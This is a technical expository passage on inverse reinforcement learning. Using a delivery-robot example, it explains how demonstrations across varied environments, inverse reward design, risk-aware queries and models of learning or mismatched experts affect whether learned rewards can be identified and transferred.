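Together with $x + 0.9y$ from the first building, this still determines $x$ and $y$ exactly if both gaps are exact. With limited demonstrations, each estimated gap might be off by 0.05. If the two errors point in opposite directions, the estimate of $y$, whose true value is 1, is off by 0.06 with the mirrored building and by 5.6 with the nearly identical one. The learner would need about ten thousand times as many demonstrations to reduce the error with the nearly identical building to 0.06.

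With $x$ and $y$ as axes, each equation is a line. The lines for the first and the mirrored building cross at 84 degrees, so a small shift in either line barely moves the crossing point. The angle between the first line and the one for the nearly identical building is only 0.6 degrees, so a small shift moves their crossing point a long way.

In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) apply this idea to any number of states. They compare the sets of shaping changes that two environments allow by measuring the principal angles between them, which extend the angle between two lines to more dimensions. If we ignore the direction of constant rewards, which all environments share, any angle above zero satisfies the rank condition. With a finite number of demonstrations, though, the angle has to be large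 enough relative to the estimation error. They also show that a reward learned in a single environment transfers when the target's dynamics are close enough to the source's.

Cao and colleagues had already warned that estimates of policies and dynamics always contain errors, so a useful system of equations must not amplify them much. Errors in the dynamics can also make the rank test give a wrong result. Two identical buildings may appear to pass because their estimated dynamics differ slightly, so Rolland and colleagues give a separate condition for estimated dynamics.

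### What the theorems assume about the expert

All these results need a reward that stays the same across environments and a known model of how the expert acts. If the learner has the wrong β but the true β is the same everywhere, the learned reward only has the wrong scale. If the true β differs between environments, more than the scale can be wrong. Suppose the owner's β in the mirrored building is half of what the learner assumes. The gaps then seem to be 0.9 and −0.45, which gives $x = 0.225$ and $y = 0.75$. The learner concludes that the owner likes turning left, when the owner only chose less carefully in the mirrored building. An owner who cared half as much about the desk there would produce the same gaps.

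In this example, the learner would have no sign that an assumption is wrong, because two equations in two unknowns with different slopes always have a solution. Larger problems usually have more equations than unknowns, so there may be no reward that fits both policies. Cao and colleagues' theorem allows for this case, in which the learner could conclude that an assumption is wrong.

Someone also has to provide the varied environments. Researchers in a robotics laboratory can easily change an object's mass or friction, but getting varied demonstrations from a doctor who treats real patients is much harder.

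### Choosing which environments to use

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) ask how few environments a learner needs if it can choose them. They assume a perfect expert and a reward that depends only on the state. They treat the reward's scale and any added constant as a choice of units, and set the lowest reward to 0 and the highest to 1. They also exclude the all-zero reward. The remaining ambiguity comes from having watched the expert in too few environments.

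If the learner can give the environment any dynamics it likes, their algorithm works in two stages:

1. Pair up the states and let the expert choose, in each pair, which state to stay in. The winners go through to the next environment until one state is left, which has the highest reward. A similar contest finds the state with the lowest.
2. For every other state, offer a choice between staying there and a gamble between the worst and best states. Adjust the odds of all the gambles at once, halving the range of uncertainty each time.

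The odds at which the expert becomes indifferent give the state's reward. In the delivery example, suppose a dry tile has reward 0, the desk has reward 1 and wet carpet has reward $-p$. The owner would prefer a gamble between the desk and wet carpet to a certain dry tile if the risk of wet carpet is below $1/(1+p)$. This threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 91% for a penalty of 0.1, so the gamble distinguishes two penalties that observation in the first building could not.

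For $d$ states and an accuracy of $\varepsilon$, the algorithm needs on the order of $\log(d/\varepsilon)$ environments. With 64 states and an accuracy of 0.01, about 19 are enough: six to find the best state, six to find the worst and seven for the gambles. Amin and Singh call it unrealistic to expect this much control over the environment.

They therefore also consider a learner that must choose from a fixed collection of environments. Their greedy algorithm picks the environment that guarantees the largest reduction in the volume of possible rewards, whatever the expert does there. If the best possible strategy achieves some reduction with $n$ environments, the greedy algorithm comes within $\varepsilon$ of it with $n \ln(V/\varepsilon)$ environments, where $V$ is the initial volume. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a follow-up from 2017, also covers the case where an adversary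 chooses the tasks. It presents generalisation to new tasks as its main difference from earlier work, which aimed to mimic the expert in the given environments.

Amin and Singh tested the greedy algorithm on a 10 × 10 grid where the learner could only add or remove walls. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had 0. They also tried learning from single mazes, using 100 mazes and ten settings of the method, but the largest error in any square's reward was more than 5 even in the best result. After 25 mazes, the greedy algorithm had reduced this error to 0.27. The better of two random methods had reduced it to 0.97, a level the greedy algorithm reached after 16 mazes.

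In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024) choose environments where they expect the current reward estimate to perform worst. They report that, in their experiments, this produced more transferable rewards from fewer demonstrations than choosing environments at random, but they offer no guarantee.

### Cycling first, then choosing

In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin and colleagues give a guarantee for noisy experts. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the learner knows β. In each of $n$ rounds, the learner picks one environment from a finite set and watches $m$ demonstrations there. It aims to find a reward whose best policy has a small loss even in the environment where that loss is largest.

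For each environment, the method calculates how strongly the expert's behaviour would respond to a small change in each direction of the reward. A change that has no effect, such as potential shaping, provides no information there. The learner adds up the information from past rounds and estimates what each environment could add where the total is still low:

1. In the warm-up phase, it cycles through all the environments, because its reward estimate is not yet good enough to guide a choice.
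2. In the active phase, it picks the environment with the largest estimated information gain, updates the reward and repeats.

For the first and the mirrored building, the gain is 1 divided by the number of demonstrations already seen there. After 50 demonstrations in the first building and one in the mirrored building, the gains are 0.02 and 1. The building where one turn in a hundred goes wrong has a gain of about 0.02, even if the learner has never used it, because its demonstrations would mostly repeat what the first building has shown. If the set contains nine such near-copies of the first building and one mirrored building, a learner that cycles through them sees ten demonstrations in the mirrored building in 100 rounds, while the active rule would have chosen the mirrored building about 50 times.

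The main theorem bounds the largest loss in any environment in the set. Leaving out logarithms, it is at most of order

$$\frac{d_\star\, d_U}{n\,m}$$

where $d_U$ is the number of independent directions of the reward that the whole set can reveal, and $d_\star$ is a similar quantity that also accounts for noise in the demonstrations. The loss falls in proportion to $1/(nm)$ because it grows with the square of the error in the reward, and that squared error shrinks at this rate. The theorem requires that the warm-up take up at most half the rounds and that $m$ stay below a limit.

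The number of available environments, $|\mathcal{P}|$, affects only the length of the warm-up, not this rate. If the learner cycled through the environments for the whole run, the corresponding bound would have $|\mathcal{P}|$ in place of $d_U$, since most rounds might go to environments that add no new information about the reward. For an environment outside the set, the bound has an extra term for directions of the reward that no environment in the set reveals, and more demonstrations cannot reduce this term.

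The first experiments used problems with 20 states, 5 actions and a set of 10 environments. Choosing among the environments mattered when the set was diverse, but made no difference when they all revealed the same information. The table gives the largest loss, multiplied by 100, over 1,000 new environments after 100 demonstrations. In the even set, rewards transferred poorly between all pairs of environments. The uneven set mixed similar environments with isolated ones.

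| Method | Even set | Uneven set |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice without a warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Warm-up, then active choice | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Environment design | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Cycling throughout | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copying actions from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

A reward learned in one environment did worse on new environments than a policy that directly copied the expert's actions, so learned rewards do not always transfer better than policies. With several environments, IRL beat copying in both sets, but on the uneven set cycling beat copying only slightly.

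Villin and colleagues also used 100 random mazes with three goals. Without a warm-up, the active rule needed 20 demonstrations to reach the loss that cycling reached with 100. The two-phase method caught up with the version without a warm-up after about 60 demonstrations. The active rule often picked unsolvable mazes. If walls block every goal but leave open space, a maximum causal entropy expert wanders at random, which shows that the ordinary squares are all worth the same. A person in such a maze might give up or keep trying the walls, so this inference depends heavily on the model of the expert.

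The theory explains only part of these gains. The theorem requires a warm-up whose length depends on the unknown reward, so the researchers used a third of the budget instead. The version without a warm-up did best, but the theorem doesn't cover it. The theorem improves on cycling only when there are more environments than directions to learn. The random problems had 10 environments and 100 features, and the maze problems had 100 mazes and 245 features, so there were probably more directions than environments in both. The measured advantage is still convincing for small problems with simulated experts. The method has not yet been tested with large state spaces, learned features or human demonstrators.

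### Learning from the source with the target in view

Sometimes the expert can give demonstrations in only one environment, but the learner also has ordinary data from the target environment. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) studies this case. The designer removes the ambiguity in the reward by normalising it, which means picking an anchor policy and stating its average reward in every state. This supplies one number per state, exactly as many as a single environment leaves open. The target data can't remove the ambiguity because, without an expert, they contain no information about the reward.

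The normalisation therefore determines which reward the learner transfers. Suppose the designer of the delivery robot states that the action "right" has a reward of 0 in every state. The learner then infers from the first building the reward for turning left that fails in the mirrored building. If the designer instead states that "right" has a reward of 1 at the desk and 0 elsewhere, the learner recovers the owner's reward. Both choices fit the demonstrations. Hao and colleagues assume that the chosen normalisation is correct and analyse what follows from it.

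The simplest procedure has two steps. The learner estimates the reward from the source, treats it as fixed and plans in the target. In practice, the fitted source values never satisfy their own equations exactly, and the two-step method passes this leftover error directly into the target's reward. Hao and colleagues solve the source and target equations together instead. Let $b_1$ and $b_2$ be the amounts by which the source and target equations fail to hold. Near the solution, the joint method in effect replaces $b_2$ with

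$$b_2 + (I - \Pi_\mu)(I - \gamma_1 P_1^\mu)^{-1} b_1$$

where $P_1^\mu$ describes the source's dynamics under the anchor policy and $\Pi_\mu$ averages over the anchor's actions. The added term works out how far the leftover error has shifted the reward and undoes the shift.

An equation with one unknown shows how this works. Suppose the source equation is $q = 1 + 0.9q$, whose solution is 10, and the fitting procedure stops at 9.8. The right side is then 9.82, so the leftover error is 0.02. Dividing this by $1 - 0.9$ gives 0.2, and adding that to 9.8 gives the correct 10. But if the learner misjudges the source's dynamics and uses 0.89 instead of 0.9, the same correction gives 9.09. Solving the equations together removes the main effect of an imperfect fit, but not the effect of wrong dynamics or limited target data.

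The joint method should therefore help most when source demonstrations are scarce and the source equations are hard to fit. But it has to solve a larger estimation problem, and the source data must cover the situations that matter in the target environment. Hao and colleagues say that it may not perform best on every finite dataset.

They tested it on a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 patient states and 8 combinations of treatments, using "no treatment" as the anchor. The target differed from the source in its dynamics, its discount factor and its temperature, the inverse of β. The learner had 2,500 expert episodes from the source and 25,000 ordinary episodes from the target. Lower numbers are better:

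| Target temperature | Policy loss, two steps | Policy loss, joint | Squared value error, two steps | Squared value error, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.171 | 0.168 | 83.4 | 6.7 |
| 0.2 | 0.0595 | 0.0570 | 72.8 | 6.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.0554 | 0.0546 | 22.6 | 2.9 |

The joint method estimated the values of patient states far more accurately than the two-step method, but its policies were only 1% to 4% better. The two-step method's errors were largest for the treatments that its own policy chose. The joint method would therefore be much more useful to a hospital that wanted to know how well a policy would work before using it than to one that only wanted the policy.

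A variant that starts from the two-step solution and then learns a joint correction produced a much worse reward. At the lowest temperature, its squared reward error was 18.6, compared with 5.6 for the two-step method and 4.8 for the full joint method, but its policy loss was 0.168, the same as the full joint method's. Most of the extra reward error came from "no treatment", the anchor against which the method measures every other reward.

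## Unseen features, mismatched dynamics and environments that drift

Demonstrations from several buildings can show whether the owner values the left turn or the desk, but they give no evidence about something that is in none of those buildings. Suppose the delivery robot moves to a building where the short route crosses a metal grille instead of a carpet. If the reward for a step on the grille is $g$, crossing is worth $0.81 + 0.9g$ and going round over the tiles is worth 0.729, so crossing is better when $g$ is above −0.09.

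The owner has never steered the robot near a grille, so the recorded choices are equally probable whatever the grille's reward $g$ is. The posterior for $g$ therefore equals its prior, unless the prior links $g$ to something the owner did demonstrate. Raising β narrows the posterior over familiar rewards but not over $g$. Choosing more informative environments, as Villin and colleagues do, helps only if one of them has a grille.

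A learner that returns a single best guess must still assign the grille a reward. If the prior is uniform between −1 and 1, no value is more probable than the others, so a program that returns the most probable value chooses arbitrarily. A robot that plans with the mean, 0, crosses the grille, even though the same prior gives a 45.5% chance that crossing is the worse route.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

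A designer who writes the reward by hand can forget the grille too. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat a written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, not as a definition of it. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environment they have in mind:

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, w^* \cdot \tilde\phi\big)$$

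Here $\tilde w$ is the vector of weights the designer wrote, $w^*$ is the vector the designer intended, and $\tilde M$ is the environment the designer had in mind. The vector $\tilde\phi$ contains the average feature totals that a robot planning for $\tilde w$ would collect in $\tilde M$. The parameter β now describes how well the designer chooses rewards.

Suppose the delivery robot's designer had only the first building in mind and considered two rewards, one with a penalty of 1 for wet wheels on carpet and one with no penalty. On wet days, the robot goes round the carpet under the first reward and crosses it under the second. If the intended penalty is 1, a designer with β = 10 almost certainly includes it in the written reward. If the intended penalty is 0, the designer still writes a penalty of 1 31% of the time. The written penalty is therefore about three times as likely if the designer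 intended it as if they did not.

The first building has no grille, so the robot would behave the same way there whether the designer wrote −5, 0 or 5 for grilles. The method therefore treats the number as no evidence of what the designer wants. This is right if the designer never thought about grilles, but it discards information if the designer chose the number on purpose.

As in Bayesian IRL, the probability has a denominator that depends on the intended reward. The denominator sums over every reward the designer could have written, and each term requires solving a planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. One samples a limited number of alternative rewards. The other runs maximum-entropy IRL as if the robot had seen β demonstrations with average features $\tilde\phi$, so more trust in the designer means more imaginary demonstrations.

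### Planning for the worst sampled reward

The posterior now represents the uncertainty about the grille, but planning with its mean would ignore it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore draw a set of weights from the posterior and look for the path that does best in the worst case. They compare using the single sample that is worst for the whole path with picking the worst sample separately at every step.

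The step-by-step version was much more robust, which the paper attributes to the limited number of samples. Suppose three unfamiliar surfaces each have an independent 10% chance of being dangerous. With 50 samples, there is a 98% chance that every surface looks dangerous in at least one sample, but only a 5% chance that all three look dangerous in the same one. The whole-path version will therefore usually underestimate the risk of a path that crosses all three.

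Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, because a feature's zero point is arbitrary. Suppose the designer of the endlessly patrolling robot had used the feature "off the grille" instead of "on the grille". This feature always equals 1 in training, so its weight adds the same constant to every reward and the posterior leaves the weight uncertain. In a building with a grille, the worst case is a penalty for every step off the grille, so a robot planning for the worst case would stand on it. Subtracting the features' average values in training fixes this. The feature is then 0 on familiar floors and −1 on the grille, so the robot stays off the grille. This reference point worked best of the three that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared.

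*Inverse Reward Design* tests its method in a grid world called Lavaland. The designer wants the robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass, and writes a reward for a map that is 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test map is 5% lava, which the designer did not anticipate. In the simplest experiment, the robot has a feature for lava. In a second, two sensors agree about every cell in training, but on the test map some lava cells look like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. The robot that used inverse reward design went into lava less often than one that took the written reward literally. In the second experiment, the inverse reward design robot headed for a target that both sensors recognised.

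In a harder version, the robot had no feature for lava. It received 50 raw measurements per cell, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. The designer's reward was a linear function fitted to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target. The robot still avoided lava, because many other linear functions would have led to the same behaviour in training while penalising lava's unfamiliar measurements. Every method did much worse when a classifier first sorted each cell into one of the three known terrains, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target.

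These results are encouraging, but the score was the share of runs that entered lava, so a robot that never moved would have scored perfectly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also chose their planning method after comparing several on the two simpler tests, which probably inflated the results on those tests.

### What caution costs

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that their robot avoids good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold, as well as bad ones. It also loses reward by avoiding new things that are harmless. If the grille is harmless, going round earns 0.081 less per trip than crossing. If it is as bad as wet carpet, crossing earns 0.819 less than going round. With only these two possibilities, going round is better on average when the chance of harm is above 9%.

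A worst-case planner does not use this threshold. It takes the detour if even one sample from the posterior has a harmful grille. Suppose the chance of harm is 1%. The chance of drawing at least one such sample is 39% with 50 samples and 99% with 500. The robot therefore becomes more cautious when the program draws more samples, even without any new evidence about grilles.

Other definitions of caution have different drawbacks. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes a cautious policy as one that prefers states whose reward varies little across the sampled weights. If every sample gives the grille a reward between 0 and 2, the grille can't do any harm, but a strong enough penalty on variation would still keep the robot off it.

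The prior can also be too narrow. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use linear rewards and note that if the features were the red, green and blue values of each terrain, probably none of their candidate rewards would be close to the true one. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) keeps the written reward linear but allows any set of true rewards for which the robot can compute an approximate posterior. Neither version helps if a grille and a tile have the same feature values, because the posterior would then show no uncertainty about the grille and the cautious robot would cross it.

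### Asking where a mistake would cost most

Instead of avoiding the grille for ever, the robot could ask the owner about it. Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose questions by how badly the robot's current policy might do:

1. Sample rewards from the Bayesian IRL posterior.
2. Compute the best policy for the most probable reward.
3. For each state, calculate how much this policy would lose there under every sampled reward, and take the 95th percentile of the losses.
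4. Ask the person what to do in the state where this number is highest, and add the answer to the demonstrations.
5. Repeat until the highest number falls below a chosen limit.

With the uniform prior on $g$, a robot that intends to cross the grille has a 95th-percentile loss of 0.73. If it asks and the owner steers it across, this one answer lowers that loss to 0.05 at β = 10, but only to 0.67 at β = 1, because a careless owner might have steered it across by mistake. The number of questions the robot asks before stopping therefore depends on β, and an overestimated β makes it stop too early.

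An older method queries the state where the robot is most unsure which action is best. In one of Brown and colleagues' examples, this wastes the second query on a state from which every path crosses the same unfamiliar colour. No choice at that state could avoid the colour, so the risk-aware method queries a different one. On grids with 64 cells and 48 features, the risk-aware method reduced the loss faster than the older one.

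The robot can also show the person a short path and ask which parts were good. A method that estimates how much information each question would provide learned more per question, but took 866 seconds to choose one, while the risk-aware method took 0.01 seconds. The risk-aware method did only slightly better than random questions on these grids, where most states were informative. On a grid with few informative states, random questions needed 3.45 times as many demonstrations to bring the worst loss below 0.01.

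In the last experiment, a robot learned where to place a vase or a spoon on a cluttered table. It imagined 50 arrangements of the table and asked about the one with the highest estimated placement error. It made smaller errors than it did with random questions, and the estimated upper limit on its error stayed above the actual worst error. A simulated person with a known reward gave the demonstrations in these comparisons. Brown and colleagues then tested the learned rewards by having a real robot place the objects, but they did not test the choice of questions on it.

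### An expert who faced different dynamics

A learner can also misread familiar states if the expert's environment had different dynamics. In *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020) consider a learner that knows how often the expert visits each state, but not the dynamics the expert faced, and matches those frequencies in its own environment.

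In their example, the agent chooses once between two actions. The first leads to a good state with a reward of 1 per step forever, and the second leads to a bad state with a reward of −1 per step forever. The expert always picks the first action, but in its environment that action slips 10% of the time and leads to the bad state. Nothing slips in the learner's environment, so to match how often the expert visits each state, the learner has to pick the second action on purpose in one run out of ten. With a discount factor of 0.9, this lowers its expected value from 9 to 7.2.

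Viano and colleagues prove that such a mismatch costs the learner at most

$$\frac{\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\, d$$

compared with a learner whose expert acted under the learner's own dynamics. Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward. The distance $d$ adds up the differences in next-state probabilities for one state and action, and takes the largest such sum. In the example $d$ is 0.2, so the bound is 18, which is the entire gap between the best and the worst policy. The paper calls the bound tight, but the actual loss of 1.8 is smaller by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. The example confirms only that the loss can grow in proportion to $d$.

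Their robust method gives the bad luck to an imaginary opponent. During training, the opponent takes control with probability $1-\alpha$ and picks the worst action. The learner and the opponent together have to match the expert's visits:

1. Calculate how often the combined policy visits each state.
2. Adjust the reward to bring these visits closer to the expert's, as maximum-entropy IRL does.
3. Find the learner's best policy against the worst opponent under the new reward, and repeat.

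The learner then keeps its own policy and discards the opponent's. In the example, if the opponent acts 10% of the time, it accounts for all the visits to the bad state, so the learner always picks the good action and has no loss. If the opponent acts only 5% of the time, the learner still has to pick the bad action about 5% of the time when it acts, and its loss is 0.95.

In the experiments, every action in a grid world had a chance of sending the agent to a random cell, ranging from 0 to 20% for the expert and from 0 to 10% for the learner. Standard maximum causal entropy IRL did worse as the mismatch grew, while the robust method stayed close to the policy for the true reward. The robust method also helped with a non-linear reward on a grid of coloured objects, adapted from Levine and colleagues' test, and in a continuous grid world. When the expert's environment had little noise, it was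 sometimes slightly worse than the standard method.

The main comparison shows the robust method at its best value of $\alpha$, which a user could not identify without the true reward. Viano and colleagues suggest setting $1-\alpha$ to half the estimated distance $d$, which requires at least a rough estimate of how the expert's environment worked.

### An expert with false beliefs

The expert's choices depend on what the expert thinks will happen. Suppose the owner wrongly believes that the robot gets stuck on the carpet one time in five and then never delivers. On a dry day, crossing seems worth $0.8 \times 0.81 = 0.648$ to the owner, who therefore prefers to go round. A learner that assumes the owner's beliefs are correct can explain the same choice with a penalty of 0.18 for dry carpet, which also makes crossing worth 0.648. The two explanations predict the same dry-day behaviour at every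 β, but what the robot should do depends on which is true, because an owner who only fears that the robot will get stuck would be glad to learn that it can cross.

Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the reward and the expert's beliefs about the dynamics together. For each recorded step from state $s$ through action $a$ to $s'$, their objective adds

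$$\ln \hat\pi(a \mid s) + \lambda \ln \hat P(s' \mid s, a)$$

The first term measures how well the reward and the beliefs explain the action. In the second, $\hat P$ is the expert's believed dynamics, and λ sets how accurate the learner assumes those beliefs to be. (Wei and colleagues describe the second term as a prior, but it depends on the recorded outcomes, so it works more like extra evidence with an adjustable weight.)

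Suppose the record also contains ten carpet crossings, all completed without getting stuck. The second term then favours a correct belief over the one-in-five belief by a factor of $1.25^{10\lambda}$, which is about 1 for λ = 0.001, about 3 for λ = 0.5 and about five billion for λ = 10. A high λ therefore rules out the false belief even if the owner holds it, and the learner would attribute the behaviour to the carpet itself. As with β, the learner's explanation depends on the value the designer assumes.

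Wei and colleagues tested these three values of λ on a 5 × 5 grid where the expert walks to the top right corner. At λ = 0.001, the expert's estimated beliefs about the dynamics included many impossible diagonal moves, most of them towards the goal. This assumed over-optimism accounted for part of the expert's route, and the corner received only 21% of the estimated reward distribution, compared with 43% at λ = 0.5 and 41% at λ = 10. A learner that first estimated the dynamics and then kept them fixed gave the corner 36%, but also put weight on squares further away.

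When the record is small, a high λ also makes the policy prepare for bad outcomes in unfamiliar situations, like the cautious robot at the grille. This happens because the believed dynamics have to match the recorded steps but can be anything elsewhere, and training lowers the value of whatever the learner's policy does outside the record. On three simulated walking and running robots with three sets of recorded data each, the two versions of the method beat earlier methods in six of the nine settings. The more exact version was less stable in training.

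These benchmarks do not test whether the method recovers an expert's beliefs. The pessimistic dynamics outside the recorded data come from the training procedure, so they are not evidence of what the expert believed. Wei and colleagues leave biased human demonstrators to future work.

### The step that assumes a steady expert

Both methods still assume that the expert's behaviour follows one fixed rule. In general, an action can depend on everything that happened before it, so the likelihood of the demonstrations is

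$$P(a_1, \dots, a_n \mid s_1, \dots, s_n, R) = \prod_i P(a_i \mid s_i, h_i, R)$$

where $h_i$ is the history up to that choice, and the states' own probabilities are left out because they do not depend on the reward. Bayesian IRL drops $h_i$ and uses the same policy for every $i$. This is the step at which stationarity enters. It fails if the building, the owner's skill or the owner's wishes change during the recording.

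Suppose the owner crosses the carpet on eight of ten dry days. Then someone puts up a barrier that makes the crossing two steps longer, and the owner crosses on only two of the next ten. A learner still using the old map counts ten crossings in twenty days and infers that the two routes are worth the same. At any β above zero, that implies a penalty of 0.09 for dry carpet, even though the owner doesn't mind walking on it. If the learner is given the date the barrier appeared, it can compute separate Q-values for the two periods while using the same reward for both.

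### Demonstrators who are still learning

A change in the expert's knowledge is harder to handle, because the learner cannot look it up on a map. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, model a demonstrator who starts with no idea what the actions are worth and updates these estimates after each attempt. For every candidate reward, the observer works out what such a demonstrator would have learned so far:

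1. Turn the demonstrator's current estimates into a Boltzmann policy.
2. Update the candidate's posterior probability with the likelihood of the next recorded attempt.
3. Fill in the rewards that the attempt would have brought under this candidate.
4. Update the demonstrator's estimates with those rewards, and go to the next attempt.

The simplest example has two actions, A and B. One usually gives an apple and the other a banana, but chance can swap them. If the chance of a swap is 50%, the choice makes no difference, and an expert who knows this picks at random, which reveals nothing about which fruit they prefer. A beginner with β = 1, who values the preferred fruit at 1 and the other at −1, tries A and gets an apple. The beginner then repeats A with 73% probability if they prefer apples and 27% if they prefer bananas. This second choice is informative because the beginner mistakes a chance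 result for an effect of the action.

Watching a demonstrator who is still learning can even remove some of the ambiguity from potential shaping. Giles and Chan built four rewards that differ only by shaping, so a settled Boltzmann expert behaves identically under all of them. A beginner's behaviour differs, because the shaped rewards lead to different estimates while it learns. With β = 5, an observer watching the beginner eventually became certain of the true reward. On a 5 × 5 grid with 25 candidate rewards, beginners revealed more about the reward than settled experts at β = 2 but less at β = 10.

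The advantage depends on knowing that the demonstrator is learning. When the observer on the grid treated a beginner as a settled expert, or a settled expert as a beginner, the probability it assigned to the true reward ended up barely above the prior of 4%, even after 181 attempts. Getting the details of the learning rule wrong did much less harm. For one beginner, the probability of the true reward reached at least 20% over most of the range of wrong settings.

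The inference was worst for the earliest attempts, which supports the common practice of letting people train before recording them. All the demonstrators were simulated, and Giles and Chan leave open whether people learn this way.

### Goals that change over time

The reward might also change during the recording, for example if the owner stops caring about wet carpet halfway through. If the reward can differ at every step, even a complete record of a Boltzmann expert's changing policy leaves one free number per state at each time step, instead of one per state. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore looks for rewards that switch as rarely as possible or that share a small set of features.

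A learner that only needs the current reward can give recent evidence more weight. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) does this with a constant step size, which lets its algorithm follow a reward that jumps at unknown times. Suppose a noisy quantity jumps from 0 to 1 after 100 observations. The average of all observations takes 100 more to reach 0.5. An estimate that moves a tenth of the way towards each new observation takes seven, but it keeps fluctuating, with about 23% of the noise in a single observation.

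Animals are a natural test, since thirst and tiredness change within hours. Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior* (2022), note that earlier methods allowed several agents with different rewards, or one agent that jumps between separate goals. Their own method lets an animal's goals drift gradually:

$$r_t(s) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_{k,t}\, u_k(s)$$

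Each goal map $u_k$ gives every place a fixed reward, and the weight $\alpha_{k,t}$ sets how much that goal matters at time $t$. A prior keeps the weights from changing much between steps. For a maze with 127 places and 50 time steps, a separate reward for each place and time would require 6,350 numbers, while two goal maps and their weights require 354. The learner alternates between updating the maps and the weights until the fit stops improving.

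As in maximum-entropy IRL, the size of the weights takes the place of β, so if all the weights fall, the mouse may care less about its goals or may be choosing more randomly. The model also assumes that at each moment the mouse plans as if its current goals will never change. A mouse that goes to the water port because it expects to be thirsty later would therefore seem to be thirsty already.

In a simulation with 200 paths on a 5 × 5 grid, Ashwood and colleagues recovered both the goal maps and the drifting weights. Models with two and three maps predicted new paths equally well, and the team chose two so that they could compare the result with the simulation's true values. Researchers couldn't choose this way with real animals, because the true values would be unknown.

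They then applied the method to recordings of two groups of ten mice that explored a dark labyrinth for seven hours. For the thirsty group, which had a water port, the method found a "water" map and a "home" map. It also found an "explore" map in one group. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) analysed the same experiment with goals that switch instead of drifting, and found similarly that the thirsty mice first head for the water and later return to the entrance. The agreement makes the broad pattern more credible, though both methods learned from the same animals and people chose the labels.

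The labyrinth also shows why a changing reward may not be enough. The port gave water at most once every 90 seconds, so its value depended on when the mouse last drank. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke et al., 2025) lets both the goals and the policy depend on past events, and reports better results on animal data than models without this history. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) presents a model that learns how much of the past matters. Its log-likelihood on new data from the thirsty mice was −0.65, compared with −0.73 for Ke et al.'s method. If these are natural logarithms per decision, the newer model typically gave the mouse's actual choice a probability of 52%, compared with 48% for Ke et al.'s method.

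According to *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025), the method with drifting weights needs repeated paths of equal length and a table of discrete locations, so it does not suit animals that move freely in open space. The labyrinth data also provide incomplete evidence for the "water" map. The mice that were not thirsty had no water port, so comparing them with the thirsty mice cannot separate the effect of thirst from that of having somewhere to drink.

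## How an error on one question passes for an error on another

Suppose the owner steers the robot through a series of doorways. At each one, the robot can take either of two equally long routes, one over carpet and one over tiles. The owner always avoids the carpet when the wheels are wet. When they are dry, the owner doesn't care and picks the carpet half the time. If the wheels are wet for half of the choices, the owner avoids the carpet 75% of the time overall.

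The learner uses a linear reward with the features "wheels wet" and "on carpet". The wheels are equally wet on both ways, so the weight for "wet" has no effect on any choice, and we can leave it at zero. That leaves a penalty $p$ for carpet, and the Boltzmann model then predicts the same share of avoidance in both kinds of weather. The best fit matches the overall 75%:

$$\beta p = \ln\frac{0.75}{0.25} = \ln 3 \approx 1.1$$

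| Wheels | Owner avoids carpet | Learner predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Wet | 100% | 75% |
| Dry | 50% | 75% |

The learner has inferred a careless owner who mildly dislikes carpet, although the real owner made no mistakes. The learner's reward function omits the interaction between wet wheels and carpet, and this omission looks like a low β. The same omission causes a transfer failure in a building where the wheels are always wet, because the learner still predicts that the owner will avoid carpet 75% of the time, while the owner avoids it every time.

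A better value of β would not fix this, because the owner wants the robot to go round the carpet only on wet days. In the delivery building where the detour is one tile longer, going round is worthwhile if the carpet penalty is above 0.17. The learned penalty is $\ln 3/\beta$, so the robot goes round in any weather if the learner assumes a β below 6.4, and crosses the carpet in any weather if it assumes a higher one.

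The error can be detected by looking at wet and dry choices separately. If the owner avoided carpet only 75% of the time on wet days, the probability of 20 avoidances in a row would be 0.3%. With 20 dry choices added, the whole record is about 5,600 times as probable under a reward that includes wet × carpet as under the best linear reward. But if wetness varied at random between doorways and nobody recorded it, the choices would look exactly like those of a careless owner.

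### A low β as a warning sign

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) uses this confusion. The robot estimates β together with the reward weights. If β is low for every possible set of weights, the robot treats this as a sign that its features may not explain what the person is doing.

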